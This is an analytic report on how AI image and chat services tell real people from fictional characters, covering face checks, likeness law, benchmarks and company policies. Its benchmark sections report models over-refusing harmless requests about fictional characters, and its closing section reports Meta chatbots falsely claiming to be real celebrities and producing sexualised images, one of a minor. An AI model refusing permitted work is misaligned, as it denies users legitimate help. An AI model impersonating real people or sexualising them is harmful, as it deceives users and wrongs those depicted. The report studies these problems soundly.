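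| Vision-language model | People it has learned from its training data | Can mistake an ordinary person for a celebrity |

*From Celebrities to Anyone*, the 4chan study mentioned earlier, found that 55.8% of nudification targets were not celebrities. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from one 4chan board between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual images and videos made or altered with AI. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model, in two stages to decide which ones showed celebrities.

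In the first stage, the model received only a cropped face and had to name the person from their features or answer "Unknown". In the second, it received the whole picture and checked any name from the first stage against the face and the setting. If there was no name, it searched again for anyone famous. Cui and colleagues added the second stage because a single pass too often mistook ordinary people for celebrities.

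On 100 hand-labelled images, the two-stage check was right 88% of the time, compared with 68% for a celebrity classifier with a fixed list. Because of sampling error with only 100 images, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. The overall accuracy also does not show whether most errors were missed celebrities or ordinary people mistaken for celebrities. If 12% of the check's labels were wrong, all in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%.

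It is more certain that non-celebrities are a large group than that they are a majority. The rise from 4.7% in earlier work is also partly due to which sites were studied, since one of the earlier sites allowed only celebrity targets. However, about 75% of the 16,876 requests on the board were for people who weren't celebrities, which supports the main finding, even though "celebrity" was defined broadly enough to include influencers with just over 10,000 followers.

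Even with perfect matching, a celebrity gallery would have missed most of the items in the same data. Cui and colleagues found 2,700 different celebrities, and the 50 most frequent accounted for 38% of the celebrity items. A gallery of those 50 would have covered about 17% of all the items on the board, and a gallery of all 2,700 would have covered 44%.

An image service could not use the two-stage check unchanged. The second prompt treats good lighting and a clean background as evidence that the person is a celebrity, which is sensible for photos that people have taken themselves. But an image generator can give anyone studio lighting, so the same clue could lead the model to misclassify the detective as a celebrity.

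Cui and colleagues also used face embeddings to find which requests had been answered. They compared the face in the requester's photo with the faces in AI-made pictures in the same thread, and treated a cosine similarity above 0.3 as the same person. Such a loose threshold would produce too many false matches among a million stored faces, but a thread contains far fewer. A service that edits the neighbour's photo has an even easier task, because it only has to compare the result with that one photo. It could check whether the result still shows his face without knowing his name.

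Google's developer documentation for its Imagen models describes a filter that detects photorealistic representations of celebrities, and lists separate error codes for the prompt and the finished image. Another setting lets developers block pictures of people or allow only adults. The documentation doesn't define "celebrity" or include the filter's error rate. In the Sony AI test described earlier, Imagen 4 refused almost none of the prompts that described a celebrity without a name, so if the filter was on, it probably missed some celebrities.

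### Generated faces that match the training data

A generator can reproduce a real face when nobody has asked for that person, as with the T-shirt photos described earlier. Some of the best evidence comes from synthetic face datasets, which researchers generate to train face recognition software on fewer photos of real people. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared six of these datasets with the real photos used to train their generators. Mai and colleagues based their doubts about similarity thresholds on this study.

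Researchers computed the similarity between every synthetic image in six datasets and every training photo, then inspected the 1,500 closest pairs for each dataset by eye. In all six datasets, they found faces that several observers all agreed were real people from the training photos. Some were near copies, while others showed the same person in a different pose or light. The developers of one dataset had already removed faces that were too similar to the training photos, but some copies remained.

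The similarity scores alone are weak evidence of a much bigger leak. Nearly every synthetic face had a training photo that scored above the threshold, which gave one false match in 10,000 comparisons on a standard benchmark. But three of the datasets came from generators trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits. By the gallery formula, a face unrelated to any of those portraits would still match at least one of them about 99.9% of the time at that threshold.

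Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel rejected many of the closest pairs after looking at them. Besides the missing and dissimilar faces mentioned earlier, they excluded pictures of young children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart.

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports more reassuring results. In the synthetic datasets tested, a generated face's similarity to its closest real face was most often below 0.4, which the researchers took as a sign that the generated faces were properly separated from real ones. Both findings can be true, because a typical synthetic face may resemble nobody in the training data while a few are copies. The scores also come from different tests, so 0.4 may not mean the same thing in both.

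Synthetic faces can also reveal which dataset of real photos their generator was trained on. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, tried to identify that dataset by examining face recognition models trained on the synthetic faces. They were right in 54.5% of cases, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven candidates. This links a model to a dataset but doesn't identify any person in it.

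The few copied faces are the problem for an image service. They may belong to people like the clothing model in the T-shirt photos, who are in the training data but not in any celebrity gallery. The company that trained the generator could search its own training photos, but at common thresholds nearly every output would match someone. The search would also take a lot of computation. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel note that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion contains five billion images.

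### When people see a likeness that software misses

Rejecting the false matches in the synthetic datasets required human review. People can also recognise someone the software has missed. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *If I Change Your Eyes, Are You Still You?*, showed 102 participants a set of 162 manipulated faces to find out which features made the original person recognisable.

The eyes mattered most to participants, who began to recognize the original person once a face had that person's eyes and one other feature. People and face recognition models also disagreed most about these faces, with people recognizing the original person when the models did not. A picture with the senator's eyes and mouth on an otherwise different face could therefore pass an output check and still humiliate her. Faces from modern generators might give different results.

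Loosening the threshold might catch such pictures, but it would also produce more false matches. If the false match rate rose from one in a million to one in 10,000, the chance of falsely matching someone in a gallery of 10,000 would rise from 1% to 63%. *Beyond Real Faces* describes two pairs of synthetic people who looked different but consistently had very high similarity scores. In *NAMESAKES*, the scores agreed less well with human ratings for Black and Asian celebrities than for White ones.

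### Caricatures, hidden faces and tattoos

Face recognition works best on photos within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable lighting, angle, sharpness and distortion. A caricature is far outside that range. If a cartoonist enlarges a senator's chin and shrinks everything else, readers recognise her more easily, but the software may be unable to find a face. A vision-language model has a better chance of identifying her because it can also use her hairstyle, a podium and the words on a placard.

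How much a missed caricature matters depends on the rule. The intimate-image laws described earlier mostly require a realistic picture, so a caricature would rarely break them. A company's own harassment policy might also cover cartoons.

A picture can also identify someone without showing their face. If a senator stands outside her office in her usual red coat with her back to the viewer, an embedding search has no face to compare, but her constituents may be sure it is her. Cui and colleagues checked up to five frames of a video and, if they found no face, treated the video as having no identifiable face. They think this kind of limitation made them undercount the answered requests.

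Tattoos and birthmarks could fill some of that gap. NIST runs a test of tattoo search, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act names a birthmark as an identifying feature. But a service would need a photo of the mark to compare with the output. When a user edits a photo of the neighbour, his tattoo may remain even if his face changes, so the service could look for it in both pictures. A model that draws someone from a name may omit the tattoo, garble it or put it on the wrong arm.

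### People whom an advertiser evoked without their face

American courts faced similar problems long before image generators. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis sued over a Dior magazine advertisement that showed a fictional wedding. One of the guests was a secretary who closely resembled Onassis. The secretary had agreed to pose, and the advertisement didn't name Onassis. New York law protected a person's "portrait or picture", and the judge held that a picture of a lookalike could count as a picture of the famous person if the advertiser used the lookalike to suggest that person. He barred further use of the advertisement.

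A face search might well have matched the secretary to Onassis, which would technically have been a false match because they were different people. But the court based its decision on the resemblance, and an output check that could tell the two apart perfectly would have cleared the advertisement despite that resemblance.

*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, evening gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. The appeals court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but let her pursue a broader claim that Samsung had exploited her identity. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

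An embedding search would find no human face in that advertisement. A vision-language model could probably name White from the wig and the board, but it could also name her in response to a harmless joke about game shows. Judge Alex Kozinski raised a similar objection when the court declined to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them. Both cases concerned advertisements, so they don't establish that every picture evoking a famous person is unlawful.

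### Why a service can't keep everyone's face on file

A gallery of public figures would leave out private individuals, such as a neighbour or a pharmacist. Adding everyone else would cause huge numbers of false matches and, in many places, be hard to do lawfully.

Under the GDPR, an ordinary photo becomes biometric data only when software processes the face in a way that allows it to identify the person. The GDPR then generally prohibits using the data to identify people, unless they explicitly consent or another narrow exception applies. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. A short list of named politicians probably wouldn't fall under the scraping ban, but it would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

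The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is one of the strictest American laws on biometric data. A company must tell people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately. A service could ask its own users for a release, but the people who most need protection from a nudification request may never have used the service.

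Comparing an edited picture with the upload raises a smaller version of the same problem. The service would have to compute an embedding of the neighbour's face, and he hasn't agreed to that either. Deleting the embedding right after the comparison would reduce the risk to him, but it might not satisfy a law that requires consent before collection.

People could instead volunteer for a gallery, much as Sora's users recorded their own likenesses. That would give the service their consent and a good photo, and a smaller gallery would produce fewer false matches. But people would have to give a company images of their faces before anyone had misused their likenesses.

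## Fictional characters mistaken for real people

The checks that protect real people also stop some requests about people who don't exist. These false positives have several causes, and the check that misfires depends on the cause:

| Cause | Example | Check that misfires |
|---|---|---|
| The character shares a real person's name | A novelist's village baker has the same name as Senator Helen Marsh | Name blocklist or entity linker |
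| The character's best-known face is an actor's | A fan asks for James Bond at a casino | Name check that treats the role as the actor, or a celebrity filter on the output |
| An original character happens to look like a celebrity | The novelist's detective comes out resembling a film star | Face search or celebrity classifier |
| The character looks like a photographed person | The novelist uploads the detective's portrait to add a raincoat | Photorealistic-person classifier |
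| The character is historical or legendary | A teacher asks for King Arthur at the Round Table | Safety monitor that treats any famous name as a real person's |

Shared names are the simplest case. A blocklist that contains "Helen Marsh" can't distinguish the baker from the senator, just as ChatGPT's filter couldn't distinguish one David Mayer from another.

*My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes what may be an accidental resemblance. The writer used Google's AI to make reference sheets showing each character from four sides, then asked for scenes with those characters. Some requests failed with vague errors such as "Safety" or "Other". When the writer asked Gemini about the faces, its answers often mentioned Jennifer Lawrence, though one said the character was not her. A reply attributed the failures to filters against deepfakes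 and advised making the faces more distinctive.

This is weak evidence, because nobody confirmed why the requests failed, and asking whether a face resembles someone famous tends to produce a name for almost any face. The writer also argued that the system should have used the watermark to identify the faces as generated. But the writer had made one of them by asking the AI to turn a friend around in a photo taken from behind, so the watermark couldn't rule out a real person.

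Better detectors of AI-generated portraits would help a little with photorealistic characters. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) covers nineteen models from nine providers. It reports that the leading models beat young adults at detection, but not at judging how likely their own answers were to be right. A model's confidence would therefore be a poor reason to exempt a portrait from the rules on real people.

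Not all historical figures are known to have existed. Napoleon did, so a check that flags him as a real person is correct, and whether to draw him depends on the content of the request. King Arthur may never have lived, and no face check could recognise him because nobody knows what he looked like. A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to identity. In its September 2026 tests, OpenAI put religious figures and religious satire in the same "other" category as compromising depictions of real people, so its results don't separate the two.

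### The actor and the role

James Bond first appeared in a 1953 novel, and several actors have played him since. A fan who asks for "James Bond at a casino" may want the dinner jacket and the setting, the face of a particular actor, or both. A picture with an actor's face depicts that actor, regardless of the name in the request or the figure's clothes, while a picture with only the costume depicts no real person.

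Several cues help to separate these requests:

| Cue | Suggests the role | Suggests the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Only the character's | The actor's, or the character's with a particular film |
| Style | Comic, cartoon or book illustration | Photograph or film still |
| Setting | A scene from the story | The actor's own life, such as an awards ceremony |
| Upload | A costume sketch | A photo of the actor |
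| Finished face | Matches nobody on file | Matches someone who has played the part |

The face in the finished image is the most useful cue, because a model may draw an actor who played the character even when the user only wanted the character. Checking the prompt alone can't rule this out. But refusing every prompt that contains "James Bond" would block comic strips, new book covers and a Bond with an invented face to prevent a likeness that might not appear. It would also do little to protect the actor, whose face could still appear when a prompt names another character. The actor needs the same protection from sexual images with his face whether the prompt names him or Bond.

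The Sony AI test includes an example of how much more a costume helps a model than a face does. Hoag and colleagues published sample results for Wonder Woman and for Daniel Craig, one of the actors who played Bond, with 56 attempts each across fourteen models:

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

These two subjects are only examples, but the refusals fit a wider pattern. Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 refused prompts about superheroes and villains more than three times as often as prompts in any other category, including celebrities. A filter meant mainly to protect actors would probably refuse celebrities at least as often, so copyright seems a likelier reason, though the error codes don't confirm it. Counting every refused film character as a mistaken identity will therefore overstate the number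 of such mistakes.

The test also can't show how often a model gave a character an actor's face. The vision-language model that judged the pictures had to give each one a single name, so it could record an actress in costume as herself or as Wonder Woman, but not both.

### Sora's test on real and fictitious children

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) contains a rare test of whether software can separate real-looking people from fictional ones. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, it rejected uploads that showed realistic children but allowed non-sexual cartoons, animations and sketches of children. It tested the classifier behind this rule on 4,974 images. The error rates here come from OpenAI's counts:

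| What the image showed | Images | Labelled "child" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 2.1% missed |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% wrongly flagged |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 0.7% wrongly flagged |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% wrongly flagged |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracies for the two adult rows. It published 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones, but the accuracies calculated from the counts are 97.37% and 99.27%, respectively.

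The classifier was meant to find real-looking children, so the correct label for a fictitious child was "not child". Fictitious children account for 323 of its 366 false positives, or 88%. It did take realism into account, since it labeled 69% of the fictitious children "not child" but only 2% of the realistic ones. However, OpenAI's examples of fictitious images are all art styles, so the test seems to measure whether the classifier can tell when a child looks drawn. It probably doesn't measure how the classifier handles a photorealistic picture of a child who doesn't exist.

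The caution seems reasonable for a new video tool, because a missed photo could put a real child in a video, while a wrongly rejected cartoon only blocks an upload. But these wrong rejections mostly affect people who draw children for a living. If an animation studio uploaded 900 cartoons of children and 100 photos of real ones, a classifier with Sora's error rates would stop 98 of the photos and 277 of the cartoons, so about three-quarters of the rejections would be mistakes. OpenAI published no results for other thresholds, so it is unclear how many more real children a looser setting would have missed.

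Mistakes about typed prompts had milder consequences. If a prompt without an upload seemed to mention a minor, Sora applied stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content instead of refusing outright.

OpenAI's photorealistic-person classifier of March 2025 may have been better with drawings than Sora's. OpenAI didn't report how it did on fictitious children, but the published precision and recall imply that it labelled between 55 and 105 of just under 2,000 non-photorealistic images as photorealistic children. If half of the non-photorealistic images showed children, which is a guess, the error rate for drawn children was at most about 11%, compared with Sora's 31% on a different test set.

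More recent OpenAI documents don't report how often requests for fictional people are wrongly blocked. OpenAI published rates of wrongly blocked content for Sora 2 by topic, such as violence, but gave no separate figure for fictional people. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how many forbidden images the checks caught but not how many harmless ones they stopped, and the same is true of the card for Images 2.5.

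### Private questions about people who don't exist

Language models have made a similar mistake with text. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. Of the harmless ones, 25 ask for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number, and 25 ask for public information, such as the address of the White House. Of the unsafe ones, 25 ask for real people's private information, and a model should refuse those. The wording is so similar that a model can only get all three kinds right by considering who the question is about.

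Röttger and colleagues counted full refusals and partial ones, where a model both refused and answered:

| Model | Fictional characters: full, partial | Public information: full, partial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52%, 4% | 8%, 4% |
| Llama 2, with its original safety instructions | 44%, 36% | 12%, 0% |
| Llama 2, without them | 16%, 28% | 4%, 0% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 8%, 40% | 0%, 0% |
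| Mistral 7B, without them | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 harmless questions, and 13 of those 16 were about fictional characters. The researchers also accepted answers saying that the requested information doesn't exist, so GPT-4 could pass without inventing anything. It did this for Garfield, answering that a cartoon cat has no immigration status. Because only 25 of the questions were about fictional characters, GPT-4's true refusal rate for such questions could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

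Röttger and colleagues think the likely cause is lexical overfitting, meaning that a model has learned to react to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole question. Famous names can also trigger refusals. With its original instructions, Llama 2 refused to answer questions that mentioned Hitler, but without them it explained why he invaded Poland. A low refusal rate alone doesn't show good judgment. Mistral 7B without safety instructions answered every question about fictional characters, but it also complied with most of the unsafe questions.

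The researchers are not very worried about the privacy results because few people ask for a fictional character's private data, such as James Bond's social security number, and a company may accept some unnecessary refusals to better protect real people's data. That argument is weaker for an image service, where requests for fictional characters are presumably very common.

These models are now several generations old, so GPT-4's 52% is out of date. *aiXamine* (2025), a later suite of safety tests, kept XSTest's privacy categories, but it is unclear how the newest models do on the fictional questions alone. Newer models still misjudge fiction. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on designing interactive stories, Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless prompts as dangerous "cyber content", and GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. The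 models seem to have refused because of the topic, not because they mistook a character for a real person.

### Harmless pictures that image models refuse

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, adapted this kind of test for image models. They used a language model to turn harmless text questions into image prompts, so that a question about James Bond's driving licence became a request for a picture of his driving record. The same model then wrote a harmful counterpart for each prompt in a smaller set. These are the refusal rates for prompts about individuals' private information:

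| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 88% | 93% |
| Imagen 3 | 36% | 58.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 14.5% | 10% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 7.5% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the columns matters more than either number. DALL·E 3 separated the two kinds of prompt fairly well through the developer interface but hardly at all in ChatGPT, where the five-point gap could be chance, with only 100 prompts of each kind. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had the same filters with stricter settings. If so, the stricter settings mostly added refusals of harmless prompts. FLUX appeared to accept harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, but that difference could also be chance.

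The refusal rates for harmless prompts probably overstate how often ordinary users were refused, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. The category is also an odd fit for images, because a drawing of a driving record looks much the same whether the record belongs to Bond or to a real neighbour, so the text has to show whose it is.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) covers newer models, though its prompts are about groups and stereotypes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race and 29.9% of those about religion. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3%. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as a request to show Persian people's social and cultural outlook. That request identifies no individual, so mentioning a group seems to have been enough to cause a refusal. Because these two current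 systems differ so much, a single figure for how often image models refuse harmless pictures of people would be of little use.

### Asking which person or character the user means

A service could ask the novelist whether Helen Marsh is the senator or a fictional baker. Asking works well for shared names and film roles, because the user knows the answer. It works less well for accidental resemblance, because a novelist who hasn't noticed that the detective looks like Jennifer Lawrence would be puzzled by the question.

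Some evidence suggests that a clarification helps. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* reports that some refused tasks succeeded after the researchers stated that the content was fictitious. Others succeeded when the researchers just tried again, so it is hard to know how much the statement contributed. A fictional setting does not always help the user either. In the illegal-activities category, Cheng and colleagues found that two systems refused a larger share of harmless prompts, which included video game scenes, than of their harmful counterparts.

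A user can falsely claim that a real senator is a fictional character. Röttger and colleagues warn that such claims can become an easy way around a model's rules. OpenAI's testers found that some fictional settings weakened Sora's safeguards until OpenAI added more.

A user gains less by lying about whether a character is fictional if the service uses the answer to decide what to draw. Once the user says that the baker is invented, the service can give her a new face and check that it doesn't match the senator's. A user who lied then has a picture of someone else and can only use a misleading caption to present it as the senator. If the user has uploaded a photo of the senator, her face is already there, so the service shouldn't relax any rule because the user calls her a character.

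### Requiring a second piece of evidence

Alternatively, a service could block a request only when two pieces of evidence point to the same real person, such as a name and a matching face. Suppose a name check flags 1,000 requests, of which 900 are about fictional characters and 100 are attempts to put a senator in a forbidden scene. Of those 100 users, 60 would lie if asked. A face check on the finished picture wrongly flags 1% of invented faces and catches 80% of real ones. All of these numbers are invented:

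| Rule | Fictional requests blocked | Forbidden pictures of the senator that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Block every name match | 900 | 0 |
| Ask, and believe the answer | 0 | 60 |
| Block only if the face matches too | 9 | 20 |
| Ask, and check the face of anyone described as fictional | 9 | 12 |

Combining the question with the face check works best among the rules that let most fictional requests through. This result depends on the two pieces of evidence being reasonably independent, and for film roles they often aren't. If a model has learned Bond's face from an actor, the character's name and the actor's face will appear together in innocent requests. Photorealism is also a poor second clue, because nearly every realistic portrait has it. A detail from the actor's own life, such as a home address or a court case, would be much stronger evidence.

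A dishonest user can also withhold either the name or the likeness. For example, someone could generate a picture of a politician in a humiliating scene without naming her, then add her name when posting it on another site, so the service would see only her face. The service could reasonably require more than a weak resemblance before blocking a harmless portrait, but it should not wait for a name before blocking a sexual picture that closely matches a real person.

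A strict two-clue rule would protect the neighbour less than the senator, because the uploaded photo may be the only evidence that he exists.

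## Real people in stories and role-play

A written story has no face for a second check to examine, so the only evidence that a character is a real person is in the words. If a user asks a chatbot for a story that humiliates a colleague, that evidence may arrive in pieces over a dozen messages. Even if a writer changes a person's name, age and hair, readers who were there can still recognise that person from the events alone.

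Every line a chatbot writes while playing a real person is an invented quotation. Many requests for this kind of role-play are harmless. For instance, someone might rehearse asking their boss for a raise, and the rehearsal is more useful if the chatbot has a description of the boss.

### A story about a manager called Dana

Suppose a user and a chatbot write a comic story together, and the fourth message includes an ammonia leak that, within this example, really happened. The conversation, town and people are invented.

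| Message | What the user adds | What the model should infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager called Dana takes credit for other people's work | Probably a stock character, since thousands of people fit |
| 2 | She runs the night shift at a frozen-food warehouse | The user may know such a place, but this is still nobody in particular |
| 3 | The warehouse is outside Marlsby, a town of 20,000 | If the warehouse exists, only one or two people could be its night manager |
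| 4 | The story opens with last March's ammonia leak, when Dana kept the shift waiting in the car park | The story probably draws on real events, and Dana may be real too |
| 5 | Her name should be Diane, and she should be blonde | The user probably has a real woman in mind and expects readers to recognise her |
| 6 | She steals the money collected for an injured worker | The story now accuses a woman who is probably real of a crime |
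| 7 | The user will post it in the staff group chat | The readers will know her |

If Dana exists, she becomes identifiable at the third message. Her colleagues could identify her from the workplace and the town alone, and her first name makes it easier. After the fourth message, other people in Marlsby who remember the leak could probably identify her too.

The model has little evidence that Dana is real until the fourth message, because a novelist could have picked the town from a map. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of stories about bad managers target a real manager, and that 20% of those stories mention a real local incident, compared with 1% of the rest. The leak then raises the chance that Dana is real from 10% to about 69%. If 10% of users with a real target go on to change the character's name, compared with 2% of other users, the name change in the fifth message raises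 that chance to about 92%. The new name makes Dana slightly harder to recognise, but it is also evidence that she is real.

As with the novelist's detective, the amount of detail is a poor guide to whether Dana exists. It matters more whether the details match real events and what part the character plays in them. A character who lived through a hurricane could be any of thousands of people, but only one person was managing the night shift when the ammonia leaked.

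A safety monitor that reads only the newest message would miss all of this, because the sixth message contains no name, town or workplace and looks like an ordinary plot twist on its own. The monitor needs the whole conversation, or at least a running list of what the user has said about each character. Later details can also change the meaning of earlier scenes. The jokes from the first message, which were about nobody in particular when the chatbot wrote them, become jokes about the night manager once the story also includes the leak.

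The internal signals that respond to well-known names wouldn't help here, because Dana isn't well known. A web search might confirm the leak but not reveal who was on duty.

### Libel in fiction

Novelists often put people they know into books, and some of those people have sued. In an American libel case, the plaintiff has to show that the damaging statement was "of and concerning" them, meaning readers would reasonably understand it to be about them. When the statement is in a novel, the court has to decide whether a character with another name is the plaintiff.

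The best-known case is *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, which a California appeals court decided in 1979. Paul Bindrim was a psychologist who ran nude group-therapy sessions. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell joined one after assuring him she would not write about it and signing an agreement. According to Hall Approved's *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, which reproduces the court's opinion, she signed a contract with the publisher Doubleday two months later, with a $150,000 advance. She also told an acquaintance she was worried because she had painted a "devastating portrait of Bindrim". Her novel, *Touching*, features a nude encounter session led by a "Dr. Simon Herford".

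Mitchell had changed the therapist's name and appearance. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell*, a summary for law students, Carroll notes that the character, Herford, was otherwise similar and that several witnesses identified him as Bindrim. The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand Herford to be Bindrim, acting as described, and upheld damages of $75,000. Labelling the book a novel made little difference. The usual notice that any resemblance to real people is coincidental makes little difference either, because someone who attended the sessions would still recognise the people portrayed.

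The decision in *Bindrim v. Mitchell* alarmed publishers. Files, dissenting, called it a "grave threat" to fiction about therapies like Bindrim's, and thought Bindrim's real grievance was the book's criticism of the method. Goodale (1980), in *Stranger Than Fiction*, reported that some publishing lawyers shared Files's fear. The U.S. Supreme Court had declined to review the case, and Doubleday had sued its own author for delivering a libellous book.

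Part of the objection is that novelists always know their inventions are untrue. An American public figure, which Bindrim conceded he was, must prove that the writer knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. The rule exists to protect criticism of powerful people, but if courts apply it literally, it gives novelists almost no protection once a reader recognises someone.

Other courts have asked for a closer match. In *Springer v Viking Press* (1983), the plaintiff shared a first name, height, weight, build, grooming habits and pastimes with a minor character whom the novel portrays as a prostitute. The New York Court of Appeals held that these similarities were not enough to identify her. A lower court had said that a reader who knew the real person should have no difficulty linking her to the character.

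A matching event isn't always enough to identify someone either. According to *A Primary Concern* (Murphy, 2003), everyone who read *Primary Colors*, a 1996 novel about a womanising Southern candidate, knew it was based on Bill Clinton's 1992 campaign. A woman involved in a literacy programme that Clinton had visited sued over a minor character who seems to have sex with the candidate after a similar visit. She lost because the court considered the resemblance superficial. Mitchell's character had reproduced much more of Bindrim's work and manner than one scene.

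A plaintiff who is recognisable in a story can still lose if readers could not reasonably take its events as fact. In 1980 a Wyoming jury awarded $26.5 million to a former beauty queen over a magazine story about a contestant with impossible sexual powers, but an appeals court threw out the award for that reason.

### What a model can borrow from libel law

The most useful idea from the courts is to ask what people who know the plaintiff would understand. The model should therefore imagine the warehouse staff reading the story, even though the model itself has never heard of Dana. The cases also suggest that a first name and a build are weak evidence, as in *Springer*, while a distinctive job combined with a distinctive series of events is strong evidence. Replacing "Dana" with "Diane" should hardly change the model's estimate.

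A court has evidence that a model lacks. It hears from the plaintiff, from witnesses who recognised the plaintiff in the book, and sometimes from a friend whom the author told about the likeness. It also has the finished book, while a model is given a draft that the user may delete.

Libel law also doesn't cover some harms. True statements aren't libel, so an accurate story about Dana's miscarriage wouldn't qualify, though it could be a cruel invasion of her privacy. An absurd sexual fantasy about her might not be libel either, because nobody would take it as fact, but she would still have to work with people who had read it. American law generally doesn't let relatives sue for libel over statements about the dead, though a chatbot that plays their murdered daughter would hurt some of them.

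In other ways the law is a reason for models to refuse less readily. American courts very rarely stop a book before publication, and the usual remedy is damages afterwards. A chatbot refuses before the story is written, and the user gets no hearing. A model that refused every story that might lead to a successful lawsuit would therefore be stricter than the courts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

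The two companies' published rules cover real people in text across sections on sex, abuse, privacy and deception, and rarely as a separate topic.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The details here come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI has revised it since, most recently on 18 August 2026, but the summaries of those revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rules on real people. They mention changes about teenagers, unsupported premises and the models' own limits, along with small edits. One of the changes for users aged 13 to 17 bars sexualised or violent immersive role-play, whoever the characters are.

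Anthropic's *Usage Policy* governs what customers may do with Claude. One version took effect on 15 September 2025. ConductAtlas, which tracks the document on its page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, detected the latest change in October 2026.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Satire | The model may invent official statistics for a satirical article | Clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction are exempt from the ban on misleading impersonation |
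| Sexual content | No erotica, except where the context makes it appropriate, such as science, news or art | No sexually explicit content, and a separate ban on NCII |
| Harassment | No gratuitous abuse of individuals, unless the user explicitly asks for it and no other rule forbids it | No shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing of individuals |
| Invented quotations | The satire example concerns a ministry's figures, not a person's words | No fabricated statements that falsely appear to come from a real candidate or official |

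Most of the sexual content rules apply whether or not the person is real. OpenAI's example of a request to tone down involves two fictional lovers on a train. Whether the person is real would matter much more if a company allowed erotica for adults. OpenAI was exploring this in October 2025, while promising a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Both terms usually mean pictures or video, so it is less clear whether they would cover an explicit story about a named colleague. NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery) also refers to imagery.

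OpenAI reasons that making up statistics isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". By the same reasoning, a model doesn't deceive a user who asks it to invent a quotation. Senator Marsh may still have a complaint if the user posts her made-up speech as news, and OpenAI notes that using its models' output to mislead others may break its separate usage policies.

Anthropic's rule depends on disclosure, which is sensible but hard for a model to apply, because the user decides how to present the text after copying it. The ban on humiliating people has no stated exception for satire, so read literally it would cover a good deal of political comedy, which Anthropic presumably doesn't intend. The company has been relaxing its rules on politics, and in its *Usage Policy Update* it reconsidered its earlier broad bans on lobbying and campaign content. It is stricter about agents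 (systems that act on a user's behalf), and forbids customers to use them to impersonate anyone, public or private, without consent.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the character and values that the company wants its general-access models to have. It relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh values such as creative expression and privacy against each other, and it doesn't count role-play as lying when the user has set it up. In Dana's story, nearly everything therefore depends on what the model infers from the conversation.

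Under OpenAI's more concrete privacy rule, the model should give out a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal one, even if the personal number is available online. The same rule would presumably stop a chatbot from adding Dana's real home address to a story but let it invent one.

### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (29 August 2025) describes the best-documented case of harmful role-play. Dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway, so recognising the person was not the problem. Users built many of them with Meta's tool, and a Meta employee built at least three, including two Swift "parodies".

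During several weeks of testing by Reuters, the bots often insisted that they were the real person, routinely made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of those celebrities in baths or lingerie. Meta had also allowed public chatbots of child celebrities, and one produced a lifelike shirtless picture of a 16-year-old actor.

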